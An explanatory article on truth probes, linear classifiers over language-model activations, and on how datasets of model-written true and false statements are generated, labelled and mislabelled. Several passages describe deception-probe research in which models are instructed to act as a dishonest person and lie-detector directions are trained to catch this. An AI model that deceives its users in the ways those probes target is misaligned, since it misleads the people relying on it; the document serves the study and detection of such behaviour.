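# Statements written by language models as training data for truth probes

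## What a truth probe is and why models are asked to write its training statements

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes partly because a chatbot can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and a working probe could flag the false one before a user relies on it. They also want to find out whether a language model has an internal signal of truth that is separate from what it writes.

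A probe learns from examples, usually hundreds or thousands of statements, each labeled "true" or "false". Researchers can write these by hand or fill in templates from a table of facts, but they often ask another language model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, to write them. This saves a lot of work, but the probe can then learn that model's mistakes and habits of style.

There are reasonable grounds to think that language models carry an internal signal of truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs one to predict text well. A correction is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth", whereas after the true version the text probably moves on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, checked whether falsehoods cluster in news articles whose events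 annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. If falsehoods fell at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was roughly double that, at 0.09%. A model that tracks whether the text so far is true can therefore predict what comes next slightly better. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer toy model on artificial data with much stronger clustering, and a linear classifier could separate true from false sequences using the model's activations. This makes an internal signal of truth plausible but doesn't guarantee that any particular probe has found it.

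### From a statement to a list of numbers

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that later layers build on. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

To build a probe, a researcher feeds a statement to the model under study (the reader model) and saves the vector at a chosen layer and token. The researcher repeats this for every statement, then fits a classifier to the vectors and their labels, leaving the reader model unchanged.

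The token is usually the last one. In these models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested the choice. They ran a model on a prompt ending in a false claim (Chicago is in Canada), swapped in single activations from a run on the true version (Toronto is in Canada), and recorded which swaps pushed the model's verdict towards "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, swaps at the statement's last word and full stop had a strong effect. They chose the full stop because vectors over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that every sentence ending in "China" was grouped together whether true or false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead average the vectors of all the statement's tokens, which gave them the best transfer between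 topics. Azaria and Mitchell did not specify the token in their paper, and Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, had to read the code to learn that it was the last.

Choosing which layer to probe is harder. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the layer where the variance between the true and false classes is largest relative to the variance within each class. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, and fitted a separate probe at every layer.

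### Two linear probes, worked by hand

Most truth probes are linear: they multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. (Azaria and Mitchell's was not. They used a small neural network with three hidden layers.) The commonest linear probe is logistic regression:

p(true) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the average penalty over the training statements. The penalty is −log p(true) for a true statement and −log(1 − p(true)) for a false one, so a confident mistake adds a very large penalty. Researchers commonly add a penalty for large weights as well, because a probe with 4,096 weights can easily fit noise in a few hundred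 statements.

The other standard probe needs no search:

w = mean(true) − mean(false)

One averages the vectors of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe.

Suppose an activation vector had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true statements give (4, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones give (1, 1) and (2, 3). The class means are (4.5, 2) and (1.5, 2), so the difference of means is w = (3, 0), and the second number doesn't affect the score. Taking the dot product with w gives scores of 12 and 15 for the true statements and 3 and 6 for the false ones. The point midway between the means scores 9, which is a natural cut-off. A new statement at (3.5, 5) scores 10.5, so the probe classifies it as true. Adding a bias of b = −9 and applying the sigmoid function converts that score to a probability of sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82.

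Logistic regression on the same four points gives a different direction. Without a penalty on large weights, it tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which here is proportional to (2, −1). Both true statements then score 7, both false ones score 1, and the midpoint is 4. The new statement at (3.5, 5) scores 2, so this probe classifies it as false. The two probes therefore disagree about the new statement, even though both classify all four training statements correctly.

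Marks and Tegmark point to this as a weakness of logistic regression. In the example, the second number rises with the first inside each class for reasons unrelated to truth, and logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel that variation. This can improve classification on similar data while turning w away from the direction in which the model represents truth. They tested this by adding each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model judged false statements. With probes trained on one set of sentences about cities, the difference of means moved the model's output 77% of the way to its output for true statements, and logistic regression moved it 13%. In the larger 70B model, the two methods were almost equal (58% and 55%). Logistic regression tends to do better at plain classification. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports the highest accuracies for logistic regression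 and a linear support vector machine, and Ying and colleagues chose logistic regression after comparing it with the difference of means.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Researchers test a probe on statements left out of its training data. Often they hold back a random 20% or 30% of the data. Azaria and Mitchell used a stricter test and held back a whole topic at a time, so a probe trained on statements about cities, companies and inventions was tested on statements about animals.

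Accuracy is the share of held-back statements that the probe labels correctly. Guessing gives 50% when half the statements are true and half are false. Azaria and Mitchell reached an average of 71% to 83%, depending on the reader model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a linear probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that, with some preprocessing, labeled 94% of unambiguous statements correctly.

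Unlike accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the cut-off between true and false is set. It is the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.95 and 0.75, and two false ones 0.65 and 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all four as true, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC is 1, because both true statements score higher than both false ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 raises the accuracy to 100%.

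The preprint of *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports a test of probes on 245 sentences written by the reader model itself, OPT-6.7b. At the 28th layer, accuracy was only 64%, but the AUROC was 0.76. The probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true, when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

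An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe ranks false statements above true ones more often than not. Poulis and colleagues found this when they trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain sentences, but their AUROC on the negated ones was close to 0.

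### A probe measures whatever separates its two classes

Those early-layer probes were fitted correctly. In the plain sentences, the true statements are also the ones where the city and the country belong together, so the training data doesn't distinguish the two properties. Adding "not" separates them, because a negated statement is true when the city and the country don't belong together. The method's basic limit is that the fitting procedure finds whatever difference separates two groups of vectors, and whether that difference is truth depends on the choice of statements.

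The two-number example shows how easily a probe can end up measuring mostly sentence length. If the second number grows with length and the true statements happen to be longer, they might sit at (4, 6) and (5, 8), while the false ones stay at (1, 1) and (2, 3). The difference of means becomes (3, 5), with a cut-off of 31.5, and the probe still sorts all four correctly. But a short true statement at (4, 1) scores 17, so the probe classifies it as false, and a long false one at (1, 8) scores 43, so the probe classifies it as true.

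Some properties that a probe might detect instead of truth are much harder to remove from the training data than length. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they concede that their results cannot distinguish truth from a property such as "commonly believed".

Deception probes use much the same method as truth probes but a different label. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed the reader model identical factual statements after an instruction to play an honest person or a deceptive one. The label recorded which instruction came first, and they left out each statement's last five tokens so that the classifier could not use whether the statement turned out to be true. Across 2,000 such probes, the choice of instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts, which included 11 synthetic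 sets of about 200 each, accounted for 2.5%. The small effect of the facts is to be expected, since the label depends on the instruction. A truth probe's label depends on the statement, so there is no reason to think the statements matter so little there.

A high score therefore means little by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is how well one can predict the label from simple inputs without the model's activations. Garg revisited four influential probing studies, including one on truth, and computed a floor for each from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

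### Writer, labeller and reader

Making a probe's training data involves writing statements, deciding which are true, and having a language model read them to produce the activations. People or models can do the first two jobs, and one model can do more than one of the three. For most of the datasets Marks and Tegmark rely on, people designed the templates and the labels came mostly from reference data. Marks and Tegmark also borrowed a set in which GPT-3 wrote the statements and people labelled them. OPT-6.7b both wrote and read the 245 test sentences above, and three people labelled them using web searches. Azaria and Mitchell also had GPT-4 label those sentences, and its labels matched the human ones 84.4% of the time.

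A statement written by a model can have a requested label or a judged label. A requested label is whatever the researcher asked for, so if the instruction was to write a false statement, the result is labeled false. A judged label comes from a person or a model that reads the finished statement and decides whether it is true. The two labels can differ. A model asked for the opposite of "Some birds can fly" may well answer "Some birds cannot fly", which is also true. A requested label takes no extra work, but it is right only if the writer model knew the facts and followed the instruction. A judged label takes a second step and is only as reliable as the judge. Many projects combine the two kinds of label. Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and then for their opposites, had two people check the results, and threw out 48 facts that either of them questioned.

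Researchers have to make statements for truth probes because ordinary text mixes truth up with style, topic and how often a claim appears, as Ravfogel and colleagues note. Templates solve part of this problem but create others, and Servedio and colleagues list several in the template-based part of Azaria and Mitchell's data. Every sentence about a company's business has the same structure, which may keep a probe from working on freer prose. The false statements were made by random substitution, which produces sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Detecting such an odd falsehood is little evidence that a probe can detect subtler ones.

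Having a language model write the statements is an easy way to make them less monotonous. Ying and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for 300 true claims in a single prompt, with instructions to vary the field. They then asked for false versions made by adding "not", swapping in an opposite, changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. They hoped that a probe faced with so many kinds of falsehood would have to rely on truth, since no single wording cue would identify them all. They filtered the results by hand but still warn that model-written data may carry "subtle biases and spurious features".

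Researchers have less control over statements that a model writes. When Marks and Tegmark built false sentences about cities, they sampled the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. Researchers can't set such proportions when a model writes freely. The model may get a fact wrong or ignore the request, which makes the label wrong. It may also phrase false statements differently from true ones, which lets a probe separate them by wording. Using what one model treats as true to find out what another treats as true is also somewhat circular, especially if both learned from much the same text.

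## How models have been used to write true and false statements

Researchers have used language models to write true and false statements in three ways. Some ask a model for true statements and then for a false version of each, some ask for true and false statements together, and others let the model write freely and label its sentences afterwards. The method determines how much checking the data needs. It also affects what the false statements are like, since a false statement written on request may not resemble a mistake that a model makes unprompted.

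### A true statement, then its opposite

Azaria and Mitchell needed statements that were clearly true or clearly false and that drew on information in the reader model's training data. They also needed the statements to cover separate topics so that they could test on held-out topics. They could not find such a dataset, so they built the true-false dataset, which has 6,084 sentences.

A model wrote only about a tenth of the dataset. The sentences for five of the six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies) came from tables and templates. ChatGPT wrote the 612 sentences for the sixth and smallest topic, "Scientific Facts". It was asked for "scientific facts that are well known to humans" and then for their opposites. One of its facts was "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain", and for the opposite it changed "cloudy" to "clear".

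Writing the opposite of a statement sometimes takes more than one change. Another false item is "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". The original was presumably that ice floats because of its lower density, so ChatGPT had to reverse both the behaviour and the reason. Adding "not" would have made the statement ambiguous, because "Ice does not float in water due to its lower density" could mean that ice sinks, or that it floats for some other reason.

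In the April 2023 preprint of their paper, Azaria and Mitchell mention only that they curated ChatGPT's statements by hand. In the published version, they add that two annotators checked the facts and that 48 were removed because at least one annotator had doubts. Yet both versions give the same total of 612 scientific facts. Most likely the check was done before the preprint, which left it out, but Azaria and Mitchell may have forgotten to update the count. It is also unclear whether a "fact" means one sentence or a true sentence together with its opposite. If it means one sentence, the removals left some statements without their opposites.

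Ying and colleagues used the same two steps for most of FLEED, a collection that covers five kinds of truth: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. They adapted the ethical statements from an existing dataset, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements for each of the other kinds. Each kind has its own standard of truth, so "Peter Pan can fly" counts as true in fiction and is paired with the false statement "Peter Pan cannot fly".

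The prompt given to Gemini for empirical facts specified basic, uncontroversial claims that are easy to verify, and it included three examples. Two of these, on the capital of France and the number of human chromosomes, also appear among the published sample items, probably because Gemini repeated them. If so, the variety of a generated set depends partly on how much the model's statements differ from the examples in its prompt.

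The request to Gemini for false versions included examples of several ways to falsify a single fact. For the composition of water, these included "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon" and "Water contains no hydrogen atoms". The finished dataset includes the false statements that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes (they have 23), that Berlin is the capital of France, and that Captain America's real name is Tony Stark (who is Iron Man).

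When the writer model produces true and false statements in pairs, the two share a subject and usually most of their words, so a probe cannot separate them by topic. But if the "true" statement is actually false, its opposite is probably true, which makes the second label wrong too.

Researchers can avoid that problem by using true statements written by people and having a model write only the false ones. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) assembled 49 existing datasets to train and test probes on many tasks at once. Trivia questions, unlike multiple-choice questions, usually come without wrong answers, so for several datasets of this kind they gave GPT-4 the question and the correct answer and asked for "a reasonable but false answer".

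The examples in their requests show how loosely "reasonable" can be interpreted. One question asks which sport the 2013–14 MacRobertson Shield was in. The correct answer is croquet, and the false answer is curling, which is plausible. Another asks for the missing word in the title of the novel *A Kid for Two Farthings*, and the false answer is "Kookaburras". A probe that classifies "Kookaburras" as false may only be detecting that the answer is odd.

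If people wrote the true answers and GPT-4 wrote the false ones, a probe trained on this half-generated data could learn to recognise GPT-4's writing instead of falsehood, a problem that fully generated data does not have. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk for some of the question sets, although their aim was to add variety. They had GPT-4 expand the short answers, both right and wrong, into full sentences and told it to leave the wrong answers wrong, so both classes got the same ornate style. One example in their prompt expands the false claim that St. Cecilia is the patron saint of dancers (she is the patron saint of musicians) and calls her "a revered figure in religious history". For news summaries, they told GPT-4 to make the false summary no more than about five words longer than the correct one, which limits how well a probe could use length to tell them apart.

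*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a much larger set of pairs, with about 10,000 false facts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote across 31 domains and a matching true fact for each. The project studies how to get a model to accept a false claim, so it sorts the false facts into four groups by how strongly they conflict with the model's existing knowledge. "Egregious" facts contradict something the model has learned well, and "subtle" ones are false but plausible. The other two groups concern events from before and after the model's training data ends.

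These facts would need sorting before anyone trained a truth probe on them. A model has no knowledge of events after its training data ends, so we can't expect its activations to separate true claims about those events from false ones. This is why Azaria and Mitchell insisted on facts from the training data. The grading would still be useful, because the true-false dataset and FLEED do not record how obvious each falsehood is, so an average score on them may not show that a probe catches only the blatant ones.

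### Both classes in one request

Natarajan and colleagues used a simpler method. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 100 true and 100 false factual statements in each of ten categories, which differ in logical structure. As printed, the prompt covers all 2,000 statements at once, and its only other requirement is that each statement be self-contained. It includes no examples or instructions for making a statement false, and it does not require matching pairs.

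Claude also chose the categories, which include comparisons, causal chains, conditionals, quantities, definitions and multi-step inferences. Natarajan and colleagues count eleven datasets, but the eleventh is a control with no statements, for which they took activations only from the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat.

The paper describes no check of the statements, by people or by another model. The labels therefore record only whether the model was asked for a true or a false statement, and in some categories they are doubtful. One category consists of hedged claims, with words such as "may" and "probably", and it is hard to write a hedged claim that is clearly false. For example, "Coffee may improve memory" is defensible even if the evidence is poor, because the claim is so weak.

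The missing check hardly affected the work of Natarajan and colleagues, because their deception probes did not use these labels. It would matter to anyone who reused the 2,000 statements to train a truth probe.

A single request can still produce matched items if the researcher asks for them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, risk and probability. For probability, they had GPT-3.5-turbo write four events related to one premise, ranging from highly likely to highly unlikely but not impossible. Because the events share a premise, they should differ mainly in likelihood. A researcher studying truth could similarly ask for one correct and one incorrect claim about the same subject.

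The same work may contain the smallest model-written truth set in use. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote five question-and-answer examples with varying degrees of truthfulness, and Zou and colleagues used them to find a truth direction in three LLaMA-2 chat models, including the one that wrote them. They used five more examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true". A person can read every item in a set this small, which nobody is likely to do with thousands, but each item also has a large influence on the result.

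### Free generation, labelled afterwards

In all of these datasets, somebody asked for the false statements. A chatbot makes its ordinary errors without being asked to, so a probe meant to catch those errors should be tested on some of them. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences for this purpose.

Azaria and Mitchell generated statements by giving a language model a true statement that was not in their dataset and letting it write the next one. The model always chose its most probable next word, so its errors were not caused by random sampling. They then discarded sentences that made no factual claim, such as one about not knowing the Japanese versions of some games. The majority verdict of three human judges became the label for each remaining sentence.

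The judges agreed with one another almost 98% of the time, including on some ambiguous sentences. All three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. The judges also marked "Brink is a river" as false, although "brink" can mean a river's bank. Researchers mostly avoid such cases when they ask a model for well-known facts and their opposites. A model that writes freely produces them, and someone then has to label each one as simply true or false.

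Azaria and Mitchell deliberately kept these sentences out of the training data. A probe trained on some of them could have learned which kinds of sentences OPT-6.7b tends to get wrong. That might be useful in practice, but it would not show that the model's activations contain a signal of truth.

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted to find prompts that lead GPT-3 to make false claims. They needed a classifier to recognise such claims, so they built CommonClaim, a training set of 20,000 free-form sentences written by GPT-3 and labelled by people.

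Casper and colleagues began by having GPT-3 continue eight short openings, such as "A weird fact:", "A random fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:". Most of the openings call for a surprising statement, though none calls for a false one. Much of the output was not factual claims, so they trained a classifier to tell GPT-3's sentences from the claims in an existing fact-checking dataset, then dropped the 15% that least resembled claims. They also used simple rules to remove sentences with pronouns, numbers or fewer than four words. Finally, they grouped similar sentences into clusters and sampled from each cluster, so that common themes did not crowd out rare ones.

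These filters also limit the kinds of falsehood that can appear. The rule against numbers keeps most wrong figures out of CommonClaim, although a wrong figure is one of the easiest errors to make. Ying and colleagues asked Gemini for errors of this kind.

Two paid labellers then judged each sentence. To qualify, they had to answer six test questions correctly. They could choose "true", "false" or "neither", and the standard was what a typical adult would think, not what an expert could establish. A sentence counted as true if both labellers chose "true", or if one did and the other chose "neither". The same rule applied to "false". If one labeller said "true" and the other "false", the sentence went into the "neither" class. In the end, 60% of the sentences were true, 22% were false and 18% were neither. (ChatGPT, given the same three options, agreed with the human labels on only 54% of the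 sentences.)

The false sentences, unlike ChatGPT's, could not be made by reversing a well-known fact. One is "The child of identical twins is also a twin", and another is that human babies are biologically more like turtles than any other animal. These sentences are closer to what a detector might be used on in practice, although the request for weird and crazy facts makes them stranger than most errors.

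The labels also differ in that they record common belief rather than truth. Labellers marked "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" as true because it is a common misconception. They marked "The blue whale is the largest animal to have ever lived on Earth" as neither because they did not think a typical adult would know it. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict common opinion, which usually but not always matches the truth. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, and the dataset's name reflects it.

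CommonClaim is also the source of the GPT-3 sentences that Marks and Tegmark used. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) explains that they kept only the sentences labelled true or false, then removed true ones until the two classes were equal. About 4,400 of the 20,000 sentences are false, so the result can contain at most about 8,800. This filtering discards statements that are neither true nor false, although Casper and colleagues had criticised probing research for leaving such statements out. A probe trained without opinions or vague claims will still give them scores, but there is no particular reason to trust those scores.

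The main drawback of free generation is the work of labelling the statements. Servedio and colleagues start from existing collections of questions and use them to generate a separate true-false dataset for each reader model. These collections include correct answers, so judging a model's sentences against them takes less work than having three people check the sentences with a search engine. Because each dataset is made for one model, it can contain that model's errors rather than those of ChatGPT or GPT-3.

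### The same facts as labelled items and as carriers

Researchers have long reused the scientific facts that ChatGPT wrote for Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, often for purposes other than training truth probes. Zou and colleagues used true statements from the dataset to find a direction for honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies these as the true scientific facts, which would be roughly 300 sentences if half of the 612 scientific statements are true.

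Zou and colleagues show a model each fact twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be "an honest person" and once after the same instruction with "a dishonest person", as in Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes. They prefill the fact as the model's reply, so the model processes the text but doesn't generate it. They record the activations after each token of the reply, subtract the activations under one instruction from those under the other, and find the direction along which these differences vary the most. Using this direction, they could identify which instruction came before a new example more than 90% of the time.

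The statement here only gives the model something to process while the instruction takes effect, and its truth has no bearing on the label. Zou and colleagues then used the direction as a lie detector, even though the data that produced it contained no false statements.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adopted the design in their 2025 work on detecting strategic deception. Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill's team trained a logistic regression on the activations from the reply, leaving out its last five tokens to hide whether the fact was true. For example, "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" has about ten tokens, counting the full stop, and removing the last five leaves "The blue whale is the", which could still begin a true or a false sentence.

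The cut does not always hide whether a statement is true. "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density" is already false after four words, so removing the last five hides nothing. A probe still cannot use a statement's truth to guess which instruction preceded it, because every statement appears under both instructions. The cut may be more useful because it removes the words that show a reply has broken its instruction, as when a true statement follows an instruction to be dishonest. A probe that used those tokens might learn to detect the mismatch instead of an intention to deceive.

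Carrier designs differ in whether they include false statements. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe with true statements only, whereas Natarajan and colleagues describe their own training facts as a mixture of true and false. This difference would be fundamental for a truth probe, but it probably matters much less with carriers, where researchers put their effort into the instructions. *Censored LLMs* compares several pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and chooses different pairs for two Qwen models.

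Models can also write the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs. Of these, 16 target particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing and white lies, and 7 are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. The other 34 phrase the contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways.

Other projects use Azaria and Mitchell's statements as labelled items, where the label is whether the statement is true. Liu and colleagues include the true-false dataset among their 49 datasets and feed in each sentence with no surrounding prompt. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also asks the reader model directly whether each statement is correct and compares the probabilities of its two possible answers. Two projects prefill each statement as the model's reply to a fixed instruction, so the label is still the truth of the statement. Ying and colleagues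 present each of Gemini's non-ethical statements as the reply to "Please tell me a fact", and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does something similar with template sentences.

Ying and colleagues also built a test that combines parts of both designs by putting true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell after the "dishonest person" instruction. They count the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

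| Source | Instruction before the statement | Statements | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | None | True and false | Whether the statement is true |
| Zou and colleagues | Honest or dishonest person | True only | Which instruction came first |
| Ying and colleagues, inverted test | Dishonest person | True and false | Whether the statement defies the user's expectation |

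The last two designs both put a true statement that follows the "dishonest person" instruction in the dishonest class, but for different reasons. Zou and colleagues compare it with the same statement after an honest instruction, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Ying and colleagues compare it with a false statement after the same instruction, so the probe has to use the statement itself. Probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's data can therefore learn quite different things.

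## How often the labels are wrong, what errors do to a probe, and how they are caught

A label error occurs when a statement's label doesn't match its truth value. This can happen because the writer model gets a fact wrong or because it produces a true statement when prompted for a false one. Some statements are also too vague to label. Some causes concentrate most of the errors in one kind of statement, which harms a probe more than the same number of errors spread at random.

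### Kinds of label error

The simplest kind of error is a factual mistake. Azaria and Mitchell had the March 2023 version of GPT-4 complete a sentence that began "Pluto is the smallest", and it wrote that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in our solar system. They attribute the mistake to the model committing to each token before it chooses the next. "Smallest" is a natural word after "Pluto is the", because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it leaves few truthful ways to end the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell say Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet, after Eris. That is correct by mass, but Pluto is slightly wider than Eris, so a fact-checker could dispute their correction.

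A statement can also go out of date. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives the example "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal", which stopped being true on 1 March 2026. A writer model whose training data ends before that date would still generate it as a true statement. CommonClaim, a set of 20,000 GPT-3 sentences with human labels, includes the claim that Barack Obama is the current president of the United States. The labellers marked it false, but it was true in 2016.

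Even when the writer model makes no factual error, the "opposite" it writes of a true statement may also be true, as with "Some birds cannot fly." Words like "often" and "may" cause the same trouble. ChatGPT's supposedly false claim that the sky is often clear when it's going to rain is hard to rule out, because the sky can be clear a few hours before rain and "often" has no agreed threshold. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a model told to write something false may fail to do so, and that its supposedly correct answers may contain unrequested mistakes.

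Other statements are true in one reading and false in another, like the claim that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine per day, which is true in winter. Researchers can settle some of these cases by choosing a standard. Casper and colleagues told CommonClaim's labellers to accept "The average person sleeps eight hours a day" as true because it is reasonably accurate, and "Harry Potter is a wizard" because it is true in the story. Another project could reasonably label both false, and a probe trained on data from both projects would get contradictory examples.

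Finally, some sentences are neither true nor false. Casper and colleagues' instructions list "New York City is a wonderful city" as an opinion, "Rice is a healthier grain than wheat" as too vague, and "Customers enjoy the new system" as lacking context. If the only labels are true and false, either one is wrong for these sentences. It is hard to say how common they are, even in CommonClaim, because most of its "neither" class consists of sentences on which the labellers contradicted each other. Those sentences make up 11.7% of the whole set, while both labellers chose "neither" for only about 6%.

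### Error rates in 2023

GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 84.4% of OPT-6.7b's 245 sentences, so it got about 38 wrong. Azaria and Mitchell gave it 30 sentences at a time and told it to copy each one and write "true" or "false". They also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.69. About half the sentences were true, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and GPT-4 scored 34 points above that out of a possible 50. The three human judges' kappa with one another averaged 0.96.

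Simple facts should be easier to get right than OPT's free-form sentences. Azaria and Mitchell's annotators rejected 48 scientific facts, which is 7% or 8% of the total, or about twice that if each "fact" was a true sentence paired with its opposite. Some of the rejected facts may have been doubtful rather than wrong, so the error rate was probably lower.

CommonClaim was much harder for a model to label. Casper and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 whether each sentence was commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither:

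| | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: false | ChatGPT: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: true | 38% | 6% | 17% | 60% |
| People: false | 5% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| People: neither | 5% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Total | 48% | 14% | 38% | 100% |

Some rows and columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The two sets of labels agree on 54% of the sentences. ChatGPT called 14% of the sentences false, made up of 6% that people called true, 6% that they called false and 2% that they called neither. A researcher who used ChatGPT to pick out false sentences would have collected as many true ones as false ones.

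ChatGPT chose "neither" far more often than people did, which accounts for 28 of the 46 points of disagreement between them. Only 11 points are contradictions, where one side said "true" and the other said "false".

The human labels, which record common knowledge, are also a weak standard, because the two labellers gave the same answer for only 60.5% of the sentences. They contradicted each other about as often as ChatGPT contradicted their combined label. This comparison is biased in ChatGPT's favour, though, because combining the labels had already moved the sentences the labellers disagreed on into the "neither" class.

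### Current models as labellers

Newer models are better labellers, but their accuracy depends heavily on whether the fact was in their training data. Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and six configurations of open-weight models. They used 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, including footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. For most facts, they made a true claim with the new value and a false claim with the old one.

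Without search, Luna gave a verdict on 345 claims and was correct on 55.7% of them, little better than a coin toss. With OpenAI's web search, it gave a verdict on 443 claims and was correct on 97.5%. The open-weight models scored between 45.7% and 58.4% without search, and between 77.2% and 93.8% when given a fixed list of ten search results.

The low scores without search reflect how a model labels facts it cannot know, so they don't mean that Luna would mislabel 44% of a set of ordinary scientific facts. Current models probably make far fewer errors on the well-known facts that fill most probe datasets, though none of the recent measurements cited here covers such facts.

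The wording of the request also affects how often a model endorses false claims. In most of Walters and colleagues' tests, the model had to end with a fixed answer line, and one permitted answer was "CANNOT VERIFY". In a separate check without search, adding this line cut Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose. Models can also miss errors when asked about several statements at once. When a short list of facts contained one outdated entry, and the models could search, Luna missed it 4.9% of the time and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, missed it 33.1% of the time.

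Claims from professional fact-checking are even harder to label. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to search the web, read pages and decide when to stop. The model labelled each claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". It averaged 70.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, the best of the systems they compared. Four possible verdicts allow more kinds of error than two, but a labeller limited to "true" and "false" has to choose one even when the evidence is conflicting or insufficient.

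Models are also more likely to accept a false statement than to reject a true one. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, reports that several models, including GPT-4, did this when judging answers. The CommonClaim table shows the same pattern. Among sentences that both people and ChatGPT labeled true or false, ChatGPT accepted 45% of those that people called false and rejected 14% of those that people called true. Yet its "false" class had a higher share of errors than its "true" class. People called four times as many sentences true as false, so the 14% that ChatGPT rejected made up half of its "false" class.

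### Random errors shorten the direction

The effect of such errors is easy to derive for a difference-of-means probe. Let μT be the average activation vector of the statements that are actually true, and μF the average of those that are actually false. With correct labels, the probe's direction is w = μT − μF.

Now suppose that a share α of the statements labelled "true" are false, and a share β of those labelled "false" are true. If the mislabelled statements are otherwise typical, the two averages become:

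mean(labelled true) = (1 − α)μT + αμF

mean(labelled false) = (1 − β)μF + βμT

Subtracting the second from the first gives the new direction:

w′ = (1 − α − β)(μT − μF)

The errors shorten the vector without changing its direction. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the class means were (4.5, 2) and (1.5, 2), and w was (3, 0). If 10% of each class has the wrong label, w′ is (2.4, 0), which ranks the statements in the same order as w. The direction reverses only when α and β add up to more than 1.

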